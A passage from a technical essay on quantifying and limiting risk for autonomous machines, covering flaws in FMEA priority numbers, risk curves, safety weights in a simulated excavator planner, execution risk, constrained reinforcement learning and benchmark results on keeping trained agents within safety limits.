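The same fault affects failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), where engineers multiply ranks from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection to get a risk priority number (RPN). *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" because it treats ranks as quantities. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) notes that 88% of the values between 1 and 1,000 can never occur, while some values can come from 24 combinations of ranks. Quality Digest (2020)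 describes two frequent failures that both score 240. One can kill a customer but rarely escapes inspection (10 × 8 × 3), and the other is a minor annoyance that inspection almost never catches (3 × 8 × 10).

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) describes how a joint German and American handbook for the car industry replaced the priority number with an "action priority", a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The table works better than the number for deciding what to fix, but an agent can't add its categories across hazards.

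Ciani and colleagues compare several other formulas, including one that puts the severity rank in an exponent, so that each step up in rank multiplies the score by about 2.7. This comes closer to how harms grow, but the builder could just as well estimate the harms directly. An agent's score doesn't need a separate factor for detection either. If detecting a brake fault lets the excavator stop in time, the fault tree can include this with an AND gate joining "brake fails" and "monitor misses the fault".

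Some kinds of ranking are unsafe even when they use real quantities. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, points out that working down a priority list of measures can give a poor result when their effects are correlated. Suppose the excavator has time for two precautions. Slowing down would reduce its risk score by 6, a second scan by 5, and lowering the arm by 3. A priority list would select the first two, but both guard against toppling, so together they reduce the score by only 7. Slowing down and lowering the arm would reduce it by 9. The agent can avoid this mistake by scoring each combination of precautions as a single action.

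### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick object to multiplying probability by consequence, even when the numbers are right. They define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its damage. They therefore prefer to describe risk as probability "and" consequence rather than probability "times" consequence.

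A risk curve displays the triplets by plotting, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The table shows points on the curves for two invented moves, both with a risk score of 3.

| Move | Harm of 10 or more | Harm of 100 or more | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the rough ground | 0.210 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Pass the site office | 0.057 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Crossing the rough ground is more likely to cause some harm, but only passing the office can cause a disaster. The curves cross, so neither move is safer at every level of harm. The risk score does not show this difference. Kaplan and Garrick say that even one curve is not enough, because the probabilities are themselves uncertain. A full description needs a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence. It may also need to separate different kinds of damage, such as loss of life and loss of property.

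A final category, "other", covers the scenarios nobody has thought of, and its probability is estimated from the fact that none of them has happened yet. For an agent, this probability should depend on the move. If every probability is equally plausible at the start, then after n moves without an unlisted accident, the chance of one on the next move is 1 in n + 2. That is 0.001 after 998 moves on familiar ground but 0.1 after 8 moves on a new kind of ground. The starting assumption is crude and exaggerates the danger, but the comparison gives the agent a reason, beyond the listed hazards, to prefer familiar ground.

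Despite Kaplan and Garrick's objection, an agent has to rank its actions somehow. A person can choose between two crossing curves by looking at them, but the simulated excavator chose a new action every 2.5 seconds, so people had to decide in advance how to compare the curves. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of damage, can reduce a curve to one number, though they warn that this loses a great deal of information. They also argue that a risk is acceptable only in return for a benefit, which is why the agent later uses the safety weight to weigh its safety value against progress.

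Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, calls probability times consequence "simple but insufficient" in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) because it does not suit people who give extra weight to extreme losses. She recommends that the analyst estimate the risks without regard to anyone's preferences. The decision maker then uses these estimates to choose the option with the highest expected utility under their own preferences. If an AI system makes the choice, its attitude to risk should match that of the person it acts for.

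A builder can put such an attitude into the severities, for example by raising each amount of harm to the power 1.2, which gives large harms disproportionate weight. The score for crossing the rough ground then rises from 3 to 5.7 and the score for passing the office rises to 10.0, so the agent crosses the rough ground.

The drawback of curving severities is that they no longer add. If the agent converts a collision with a harm of 100 and toppling with a harm of 40 separately, it gets 251 and 84, which sum to 335. A state that contains both has a harm of 140, which converts to 376. The agent must therefore return to scoring whole states and account for the correlation between hazards. Summing over hazards is exact only for someone who is neutral about risk and whose severities add.

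An agent that chooses actions by a single risk score can still keep the terms that make up the score. Each term contains a hazard, a probability and a severity, much like one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. If the agent stores these terms with each decision, reviewers can see whether a score of 3 came from frequent bumps or from a small chance of a death.

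## Balancing risk against the task and looking ahead

From risk scores alone, an agent can tell which move is safest, and on a building site the safest move is often to stay parked. To get the excavator to its target, Seward and colleagues also give each action a task value, which measures how much closer the action brings the machine to its destination. The total value of action a combines the two:

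V(a) = W × V_safe(a) + (1 − W) × V_task(a)

V_safe, the safety value, is the negative of the risk score, and W is the safety weight. The agent takes the action with the highest total, considering only the task when W = 0 and only safety when W = 1. The task value doesn't depend on the terrain, so only the safety value can make the excavator swerve around a trench.

### What the safety weight means

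Suppose a cautious move has a safety value of −0.2 and a task value of 0.3, and a bold move has −0.6 and 0.9. Their totals are 0.3 − 0.5W and 0.9 − 1.5W, so the cautious move scores higher when W is above 0.6. The builder then doubles every severity, perhaps by changing the unit of harm. The site and the safety ranking of the moves stay the same, but the safety values become −0.4 and −1.2, and the cautious move scores higher when W is above about 0.43. An agent with a W of 0.5 would switch from the bold move to the cautious one.

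The weight therefore has meaning only relative to the units of harm and progress. At a weight of W, one unit of risk cancels out W/(1 − W) units of task value. That is 1 unit at a weight of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so small changes to a weight near 1 have large effects. The 2007 paper describes a weight of 0.5 as weighting safety and the task equally, which is true only if the builder has chosen units in which one unit of harm matters as much as one unit of progress.

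When people set weights, they tend to overlook the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes swing weighting, in which each weight reflects this gap as well as the criterion's importance. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on whether people's weights grow with the gap, as they should. When people directly stated how important each attribute was, their weights did not change with the gap. A site manager who rates the importance of safety from 0 to 1 may therefore give the same answer whether the worst possible accident is a scratched panel or a death.

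Asking about a specific trade works better. Suppose the manager would accept 2 metres less progress to avoid a 1% chance of toppling. If toppling has a severity of 40 and each metre of progress is worth one unit, then 0.4 units of risk are worth 2 units of task value. Each unit of risk is therefore worth 5 units of task value, which makes the weight on risk 5/6, or about 0.83.

Some reasonable compromises never get the highest score, whatever the weight W. For example, suppose three moves have safety values of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9 and task values of 0, 0.4 and 1. The middle move beats the safest only when W is below 0.5, and the boldest only when W is above 0.6, so the agent will never choose it. An agent that maximised progress under a limit on risk could.

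### The excavator and the trench

Seward and colleagues tested the weighting in a simulated world with sloping ground, where a trench lay across the excavator's planned path. The controller chose an action every 2.5 seconds, looking two steps ahead. A lower-level controller turned each choice into steering and drive signals. The excavator could also stop and observe the terrain with its laser scanner.

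The researchers varied the safety weight and the quality of the excavator's prior map. They varied the map's uncertainty about the trench's position in some runs and about the tilt of the ground in others, where the standard deviation was 0, 3, 5 or 8 degrees. The excavator turned away from the trench earlier when they raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.75, and also when the trench's position was less certain.

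The clearest numbers come from the runs with a tilt uncertainty of 8 degrees. The last two columns follow from the published counts.

| Safety weight | Decisions | Stops to observe | Moves | Time at 2.5 s per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 52.5 s |
| 0.5 | 22 | 1 | 21 | 55 s |
| 0.75 | 31 | 9 | 22 | 77.5 s |
| 0.9 | 49 | 23 | 26 | 122.5 s |

Raising the safety weight from its lowest value to its highest more than doubled the journey time, and 23 of the 28 extra decisions were stops to look. At a weight of 0.9, the excavator stopped after almost every move. In a related set of runs with a weight of 0.1, safety counted for so little that the excavator failed to avoid the trench.

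These results show that changing one number can make the machine more cautious, and that the planner chooses to collect information without a rule for when to do so. They are much weaker evidence that the excavator was safe. The paper plots the average and maximum risk in each run, and both fall as the weight rises, but this is the robot's own estimate of risk. For any fixed set of moves, raising the weight can only shift the choice towards a move with a better estimated safety value. The plotted risk would therefore tend to fall even if the estimates had little to do with the real danger. The simulator contains the true terrain, so a better test would be to count how often the excavator toppled in many runs at each weight, but the paper does not give such counts.

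At a given weight, the estimated risk rose only slightly as the map got worse, because the excavator made up for poor information by driving more carefully and looking more often. This depends on the agent having an accurate estimate of the map's error. If the map had been wrong by 8 degrees while the agent assumed an error of 3, the agent would have had less reason to stop.

### Looking further ahead

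With a two-step look-ahead, the agent considers only the next five seconds. The excavator travels one metre in that time at the track speed of 0.2 metres per second used in the paper's worked example. Seward and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore steer towards the trench. By the time the trench affected the scores, the excavator might need a sharp turn on sloping ground, which can set it rocking, when a gentle turn a few metres earlier would have been enough. The same limitation appeared near the target, where the excavator lined itself up with the slope without allowing for another turn it would soon have to make.

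Planning more steps ahead is one remedy, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an agent has 20 actions and each can lead to four different observations, it has 80 branches to evaluate after one step, 6,400 after two and 512,000 after three. Seward and colleagues found the method fast enough for real-time use, but reported that processing time rose steeply beyond one step. They proposed pruning the less probable branches. Pruning by probability alone is risky, because a branch with a 1% probability and a severity of 100 adds as much to the score as a certain harm with a severity of 1.

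Planners have improved a great deal since then. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) say in *Think Fast and Far* that existing planners for partially observable problems tend to do badly beyond about 15 steps. They present one that handled problems needing up to 3,000 steps. It searches over whole routes instead of single actions. The planner draws a possible present state from the agent's belief, picks a useful destination, such as the goal or a landmark where the agent can check its position, and uses a very fast motion planner to find a path between them. Each path becomes one branch of the search. The planner also averages over the paths it has sampled, giving better ones more weight, so it never has to compare every possible action.

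In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze with danger zones without being told which of two places it had started from. It could read its position only at certain landmarks, so even the shortest solution required detours and took about 100 steps. With one second of planning time, a standard planner called POMCP failed in all 30 runs, while the new planner succeeded in 80% or 90% of them, depending on how it picked destinations. Following the motion planner's paths without planning for uncertainty worked in at most half the runs. The new method makes long look-ahead practical, but a planner that fails in one run out of ten still needs other safeguards on a building site.

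A long horizon also conflicts with quick reactions. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that safety often requires frequent decisions, while performance benefits from longer horizons and coarser steps, so a single search handles both poorly. One solution is to plan at several levels. In the 2007 design, an upper level would account for safety when planning the route, and a lower level would do so again when choosing each move. Seward and colleagues left building and testing the full system to future work.

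### The chance of ever having an accident

To compare long plans, the agent has to combine the risks of their steps. Suppose each step has a 0.001 probability of toppling, independent of the others. Over 100 steps, these probabilities add up to 0.1, but the probability of toppling at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. The difference grows with the length of the plan. Over 1,000 steps, the sum is 1.0, but the probability of toppling at least once is about 0.63.

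The sum is the expected number of accidents if the machine could carry on after each one. That is the right measure for minor harms, such as scraping a fence. When the first accident ends the plan, as toppling does, the agent needs the probability of ever having one. Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, call this the execution risk and compute it recursively. For a plan that takes action a in state s, the formula is

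F(s) = r(s) + (1 − r(s)) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × F(s′)

Here r(s) is the probability of failure in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The plan fails either at this step or, if it survives this step, later. The agent calculates the execution risk backwards from the last step. If three successive steps have failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the execution risk is 0.05 at the last step, 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069 at the middle one, and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.069 = 0.078 at the start.

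Calculating execution risk can change which route an agent chooses, because a route with less risk per step can be riskier overall if it is longer. A route with a risk of 0.0005 per step has an execution risk of 13.9% over 300 steps, while a route with a risk of 0.001 per step has an execution risk of 9.5% over 100 steps.

An agent that is unsure of its state has to take more care. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) combines the probability p of failing now and the probability p′ of failing later as p + (1 − p)p′, assuming that the two failures are independent, but often they are not. Suppose the excavator drives 100 steps along a bank that is equally likely to be firm or soft. On firm ground it never topples, and on soft ground it topples with probability 0.02 at each step. The average risk at the first step is 0.01, and treating every step as an independent 0.01 gives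 an execution risk of 63%. The true figure is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 43%. Each safe step is evidence that the bank is firm, so the agent should compute p′ from the belief it would hold after surviving the present step.

Moss and colleagues also let the planner discount future failures, as planners commonly do with future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady risk of 0.001 per step totals about 1% over 100 steps, compared with 9.5% without discounting. The discounted total is no longer the probability of an accident, and using it favours plans that postpone the danger.

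Estimating execution risk can also reduce the work of planning. Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived execution risk for partially observable problems and used an optimistic estimate of it to guide the search. The planner can stop exploring any branch that is too risky even on that estimate. Moss and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the agent's belief, so the planner can account for dangers beyond the last step of a fairly short search.

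### Why it can pay to stop and look

A scan is valuable because it lets the agent make a better choice afterwards, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will miss that value.

Suppose a trench lies across the direct route with probability 0.2. Driving straight has a task value of 1 and a risk score of 10 if the trench is there. A detour has a task value of 0.4 and no risk. With a safety weight of 0.5, driving straight scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and the detour scores 0.2. Stopping to scan scores −0.05 because it wastes time worth 0.1 of task value. A one-step planner therefore takes the detour.

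A two-step planner considers what it would do after each scanner reading. Suppose the scanner reports a trench 90% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't:

- The scanner reports clear ground with probability 0.66. The chance of a trench then falls to 3%, and driving straight on scores 0.35.
- The scanner reports a trench with probability 0.34. The agent then takes the detour, which scores 0.2.

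The average is 0.66 × 0.35 + 0.34 × 0.2, or about 0.30. After subtracting 0.05 for the lost time, scanning first scores 0.25, which is higher than the immediate detour's score.

A scan is worthwhile only if some reading would change what the agent does. With a weight of 0.1, the agent in this example would drive straight on even after a scan showed a trench, so it has no reason to scan. With a weight of 0.9, it would need two clear readings before driving straight on. This helps explain why the simulated excavator never stopped to look when the weight was 0.25 but stopped 23 times when it was 0.9.

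The second reading counts for this much only if its errors are independent of the first reading's errors. Dust that hides the trench from one scan will probably hide it from another a few seconds later. An agent that ignores this will stop too often and become too confident. Moving to a place with a clearer view may work better, but the agent must plan further ahead to choose that move. In a standard test that Moss and colleagues use, the agent has to stop at a target position, but its position readings are most accurate about ten steps away. A good plan may start by moving away from the target, and a two-step planner would not account for the benefit of doing so.

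### When caution stops the task

If standing still has no risk and no task value, a move beats it only when the move's risk per unit of progress is below (1 − W)/W. This limit is 1 when the weight W is 0.5 and 0.11 when W is 0.9. If every available move is above the limit and further scans can't bring one below it, the agent stays where it is indefinitely.

Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes the original definition, in which a robot in a complex enough environment judges every way forward unsafe and stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Sun and colleagues argue that robots are also too cautious in sparse crowds. They cite one study in which performance was already three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots froze completely only at 0.55.

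Sun and colleagues suggest that a robot can be too cautious because it misjudges how far people will make room for it. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door wide enough for both. The robot predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, so it dodges out of the way, although the pedestrian would probably have moved over. Lowering the safety weight would get this robot through the door, but would also make it less careful around trenches, where its estimates may be right. Correcting the prediction is a better remedy, though Sun and colleagues demonstrate their correction only on this one doorway.

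Excessive margins for uncertainty can have the same effect. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) note that a planner may find no permissible move if it treats conservative margins as absolute limits. Their planner is allowed to exceed these limits while it searches for a path. Before the robot moves, a separate check tests the path and a fallback manoeuvre against error margins that adapt to the accuracy of recent predictions.

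Waymo's driverless taxis had a related problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power failure affected nearly a third of the city. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams. A check that delays one car by a few seconds on a normal day held up traffic when many cars needed it together, so an agent that assumes requests for information always cause the same delay will make too many of them in such an emergency.

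Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This improves the car's estimate of its situation without changing how heavily it weighs safety. The company also suspended the service during the outage and had cars pull over, partly to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles. A car that stops in a junction can be a hazard to others, so a planning agent should score the risk of standing still instead of assuming it is zero.

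## Limiting risk: constrained planning and reinforcement learning

With a safety weight, enough progress can pay for any amount of risk. A site manager may instead want the excavator to work as fast as it can while keeping the chance of an accident below 1% on every job. The standard model for such a rule is the constrained Markov decision process. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, define it as an ordinary Markov decision process with two additions, a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d. The agent looks for the policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves

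maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

V(π) is the expected total reward under the policy, and C(π) is the expected total cost, both usually discounted over time. If the cost of an action is its risk score, C(π) is the expected harm from the agent's actions over the whole job. If the cost is 1 at the first accident and 0 at every other step, the undiscounted C(π) is the probability of ever having an accident.

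### A weight that adjusts itself

Most learning algorithms turn the limit into a price. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, called the Lagrangian:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. While λ stays fixed, the agent simply maximises V(π) − λC(π), as it would with a safety weight W for which W/(1 − W) = λ. A multiplier of 3 therefore does the same job as a weight of 0.75. The difference is that nobody has to choose it. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

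λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight on harm rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The builder states how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm searches for the weight that produces that amount.

The search can fail even in a very small problem. Suppose the excavator has only three policies, and the limit on risk is 0.01.

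| Policy | Risk | Return | Score at λ = 300 | Score at λ = 500 | Score at λ = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.01 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Bold | 0.02 | 10 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The moderate policy is the best single policy within the limit, but like the middle move that no safety weight selects, it never scores highest at any fixed value of the multiplier λ. For it to do so, λ would have to be both below 400 and above 600. With a step size of 1,000 and a starting λ of 495, the agent picks the bold policy and breaks the limit by 0.01, so λ rises to 505. The agent then picks the cautious policy, λ falls back to 495, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

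The alternation has an average risk of 0.01, which meets the limit, and an average return of 5, which is more than the moderate policy earns. But when training stops, the builder is left with either a policy twice as risky as allowed or one that does nothing.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is a general problem. Under standard assumptions, an agent that keeps updating its multipliers meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, but its current policy may never be a good one. Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, which no fixed combination of rewards can ensure. They solve the problem by giving the policy the multipliers as an extra input and continuing to update them after training. An excavator built this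 way would take more risk until it had used up its risk allowance, then operate more cautiously until the allowance recovered.

### Whether to toss a coin

The excavator could get the same average by tossing a coin before each job to choose between the cautious and the bold policy. Randomised policies like this are generally best under a limit on expected cost, and they need little randomness. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) explains that, with a single limit, an optimal policy needs only one more action than a deterministic policy uses.

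The coin and the moderate policy both lead to about 10 accidents in 1,000 jobs, so they carry the same risk if risk means the probability of an accident on a job. Expected harm is therefore no reason to reject the coin, which earns 5,000 units of return instead of 4,000.

But all 10 accidents under the coin-flip policy happen on jobs where the machine was working at twice the permitted risk. An investigator who asked why the excavator took more risk that day would learn that the choice was random. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) raises this concern about accountability, and adds that unpredictable behaviour makes machines harder to debug and more dangerous for anyone who has to intervene manually. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving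 car that changes lanes at random.

McMahan distinguishes limits on the average cost from "almost sure" limits, which the total cost must respect in every possible run, and "anytime" limits, which the running total may never exceed. A car with 10 litres of fuel that needs 5 litres on half its trips and 15 on the others meets an average limit of 10 but runs out of fuel on half its trips. Randomising between actions does not help an agent meet a limit that applies at every step. Mixing a forbidden action with a safe one brings the average cost at that step within the limit, but *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that the violation then moves to the next step in the runs where the agent took the forbidden action.

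Linear programming quickly finds the best randomised policy under an average limit, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy as close to the optimum as the user likes in a reasonable time. Avoiding randomness often reduces performance only slightly. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) found the loss negligible in most of its test problems, though substantial in some. For a machine that can kill somebody, the moderate policy seems the better choice, because every job meets the limit, even though the policy gives up a fifth of the return.

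### Cliff World

A planner can also enforce a limit on risk without converting it into a penalty. Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016) built such a planner in *Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences*, in response to the excavator work. They adopted Seward and colleagues' idea of representing hazards as states, but criticised the 2007 paper for giving no firm theoretical basis for the size of its penalties. The criticism is justified for the paper's worked example, whose safety ratings have no stated unit. It is weaker when a builder derives severities from the cost of injuries, but even then the method provides no way to determine how large the safety weight should be.

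Their planner keeps risk separate from every other objective. It discards any action whose risk exceeds a hard limit, and also treats risk as something to minimise among the actions that remain. A separate risk model calculates the probability of each hazard. Another small model tracks what the system is doing, such as taking off or cruising, and switches risk models on and off to match.

Cliff World, a four-by-four grid, illustrates the reason for a separate risk model. A robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The two squares between those corners are a cliff. The ground slopes in the two middle columns, and the robot may slip down one square as it leaves a square there. The sampling-based planner simulates 100,000 random futures and builds its plan from what happens in them.

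This worked well when the chance of a slip was 0.5, because the simulated robot often fell off the cliff. Eastwood and colleagues then lowered the chance of a slip to one in a million and set the acceptable risk of a fall at one in 100 million. The planner sent the robot up one square, along the cliff edge, and down to the goal. This route is the shortest, but its risk is about a hundred times the limit. The chance of a slip occurring in 100,000 samples is at best 10%, so the planner had almost certainly never encountered the danger.

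Taking more samples would not solve the problem, because the planner would need about 3 million to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one slip. To confirm by sampling alone that a route meets the limit of one in 100 million, it would need about 300 million simulated trips without a fall.

With a risk model, the robot went up two squares before turning right, which kept it one square from the edge. The risk model needs no samples because it multiplies the probabilities directly. Eastwood and colleagues describe two versions. One copies the slip probabilities from the planner's own model. The other uses an extra sensor for the distance to the cliff and has three states: normal, near the edge and at the edge. This second version is very close to a fault tree with distance as its basic event, and a fault tree would work equally well here. A fault tree can turn a one-in-a-million component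 failure into a hazard probability with a few multiplications.

The example is tiny, and it was easy to see which squares were dangerous. Eastwood and colleagues don't settle how to build a valid risk model for a real system. They also note that a sampling planner isn't guaranteed to find a safe plan by a given time, so a real machine would need a fixed fallback.

### Choosing among the plans that are left

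Several plans usually meet the risk limit. To choose between them, Eastwood and colleagues apply the British safety principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, an operator must reduce a risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They suggest that spending more than £5 million per life saved might count as disproportionate.

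Their rule sorts the plans from safest to riskiest and starts with the safest. It moves on to the next plan only if staying put would be grossly disproportionate. This example uses invented figures:

| Plan | Chance of a death | Cost of the job | Saving per extra expected death, compared with the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | £40 | – |
| B | 2 in a million | £25 | £7.5 million |
| C | 5 in a million | £20 | £1.7 million |
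| D | 6 in a million | £1 | £19 million |

Choosing plan A over B would cost £7.5 million per life saved, so the rule moves to B. Choosing B over C would cost only £1.7 million per life saved, so the rule stops at B. It never compares B with D, although moving from B to D would save £6 million per extra death and so pass the same test. Comparing only neighbouring plans can therefore make the rule stop too early, but the agent then has a safer plan than the principle requires.

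The figure of £5 million per life is an exchange rate between risk and money, so below the limit the agent again uses something very like a safety weight. The hard limit also stops the agent from exceeding a set level of risk, however much money that would save.

### Planning to a failure bound

Engineers commonly specify how often a system may fail, which avoids putting a value on every outcome. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) applies this practice to planning. The user supplies a small number ε, and the planner must find a plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. This requirement is called a chance constraint. Chance constraints suit fault trees well because they limit the probability of the top event. They don't account for severity, so each kind of accident needs its own limit.

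The bound also lets the planner stop early. The planner adds up the probabilities of the branches that already reach the goal, extends the most probable unfinished branch next, and ignores the remaining branches once the total exceeds 1 − ε.

Like gate arithmetic, this calculation goes wrong when outcomes depend on each other. In Goldman and Boddy's example, a skier can drive to either of two resorts. A blizzard occurs with probability 0.1, and each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise. A plan to try one road and then the other fails 8.1% of the time, but a planner that treats the roads as independent calculates 0.8% and would accept the plan if ε were 5%. Goldman and Boddy avoid this error by building a Bayesian network alongside the plan, with the blizzard as a common cause of the conditions on both roads.

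Later planners, including the one by Santana and colleagues, extended chance constraints to agents that are unsure of their state, but produced only deterministic policies. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) allows randomised policies, which can achieve more reward under the same risk bound. The problem is computationally hard in both cases, and McMahan points out that for deterministic policies under a chance constraint, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation.

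### How well trained agents keep to a limit

Without a model to plan with, an agent can learn to stay within a risk limit by trial and error. The Lagrangian method does this with an adjustable penalty for risk. Constrained policy optimisation instead changes the policy in small steps, choosing at each step the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted risk within the limit.

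CRAX, a recent benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, tests these methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, such as steering between hazards or walking under a low ceiling. Every agent trained for 500 million steps, with ten repeats. The table shows the share of tasks on which each method's finished policy met the limit, and how often each method earned the highest reward of any safe policy.

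| Method | How it treats cost | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe score, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | adjusts a multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | restricts each policy update | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O | raises a penalty when the limit is broken | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

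The fixed penalty did as well as the adjustable one on the easy tasks but much worse when there were more hazards. This is the best evidence here for preferring a limit to a penalty weight when conditions change, since a penalty that suits one site can be much too low for the next. However, PPOLag rarely earned the most reward, though it kept to the limit almost everywhere. When Tomilin and colleagues varied its limit, tightening it reduced the reward far more than loosening it by the same amount increased it.

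In these results, a policy counts as safe if its cost averages less than 25 per episode, so a robot that brushes against a hazard in every episode can still count as safe.

The results also describe finished policies, and an agent may do a lot of damage during training. Tomilin and colleagues compared the training records of four methods on a task where a humanoid robot had to walk below a speed limit. All four ended within the limit, but three had broken it during training, and P3O had exceeded it by more than the whole allowance on average. On some tasks every method broke the limit noticeably, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover what is dangerous before it can avoid it.

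Other recent work finds the same two weaknesses. Most of the algorithms tested in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) struggled to find a consistently safe policy because they oscillated around the limit, much as the excavator's multiplier does between 495 and 505. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often an agent is over the limit after the first 30% of training and how long it takes to get back under. Its method oscillates less than Lagrangian methods and recovers faster. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), constrained policy optimisation was among the quickest algorithms to reduce violations on a task with stock limits, but it also broke them at first. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that violations became much rarer late in training. Its algorithm also gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability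 of staying safe, which other learning methods lack.

These benchmarks train one agent at a time. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) proposes five open problems, three of which concern groups of agents. The difficulty is that risk accumulates across agents. If five excavators on a building site each keep to a 1% chance of an accident and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident on the site is almost 5%.

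### Learning from predicted accidents

An agent with a model of its surroundings can learn from simulated accidents instead of real ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), the engineer specifies a set of unsafe states, such as a robot lying on its side. The agent learns a model from experience, predicts a few steps ahead, and receives a heavy penalty whenever a predicted path enters an unsafe state.

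The engineer doesn't have to list the states from which an accident is unavoidable. In one such state, a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. The collision hasn't happened yet, but every path the agent predicts from there ends in a penalty, so the agent learns to slow down earlier. This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead, which for a car means at least the time it takes to stop.

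Thomas and colleagues also work out how large the penalty has to be, which is the kind of justification that Eastwood and colleagues found missing in 2007. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the discount factor is γ, and an unavoidable accident happens within H steps. After an accident, the agent receives a reward of −C at every step forever. A safe action then always beats an unsafe one if

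C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an accident within 10 steps, the penalty C must exceed 0.11. If the accident could take 100 steps, C must exceed 1.73, because the agent can collect rewards on the unsafe path for longer and discounts the penalty more heavily.

This penalty is just large enough that no reward can compensate for an accident that is certain to follow, however bad or minor the accident is. The proof assumes that each action has one definite result, and that the learned model gives a set of possible results that always includes the true one. The agent then plans for the worst result in the set. On a real slope, that set would nearly always include toppling, so the excavator would not move. Thomas and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, in which planning for the worst case made their agent too cautious to explore.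 The version they tested therefore uses an average over several models, which the proof does not cover. On four simulated running and walking robots, that version still had far fewer accidents than several methods without a model, for about the same reward. *CAPSULE* (2026), which also learns a model, reports a similar advantage over a Lagrangian method.

A fault tree could supply the set of unsafe states. The toppling tree already determines whether any combination of tilt, speed, rotation and ground would cause toppling, so the learned model would only have to predict those quantities. The agent would use the tree's logic but not its probabilities.

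### Shields

A shield leaves the agent's learning alone and removes dangerous actions from its list of options. It is a close relative of the safety manager that the Lancaster engineers proposed in 1996. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to compute one from a model of the surroundings and a written definition of safety. The risk of taking action a in state s, looking h steps ahead, is

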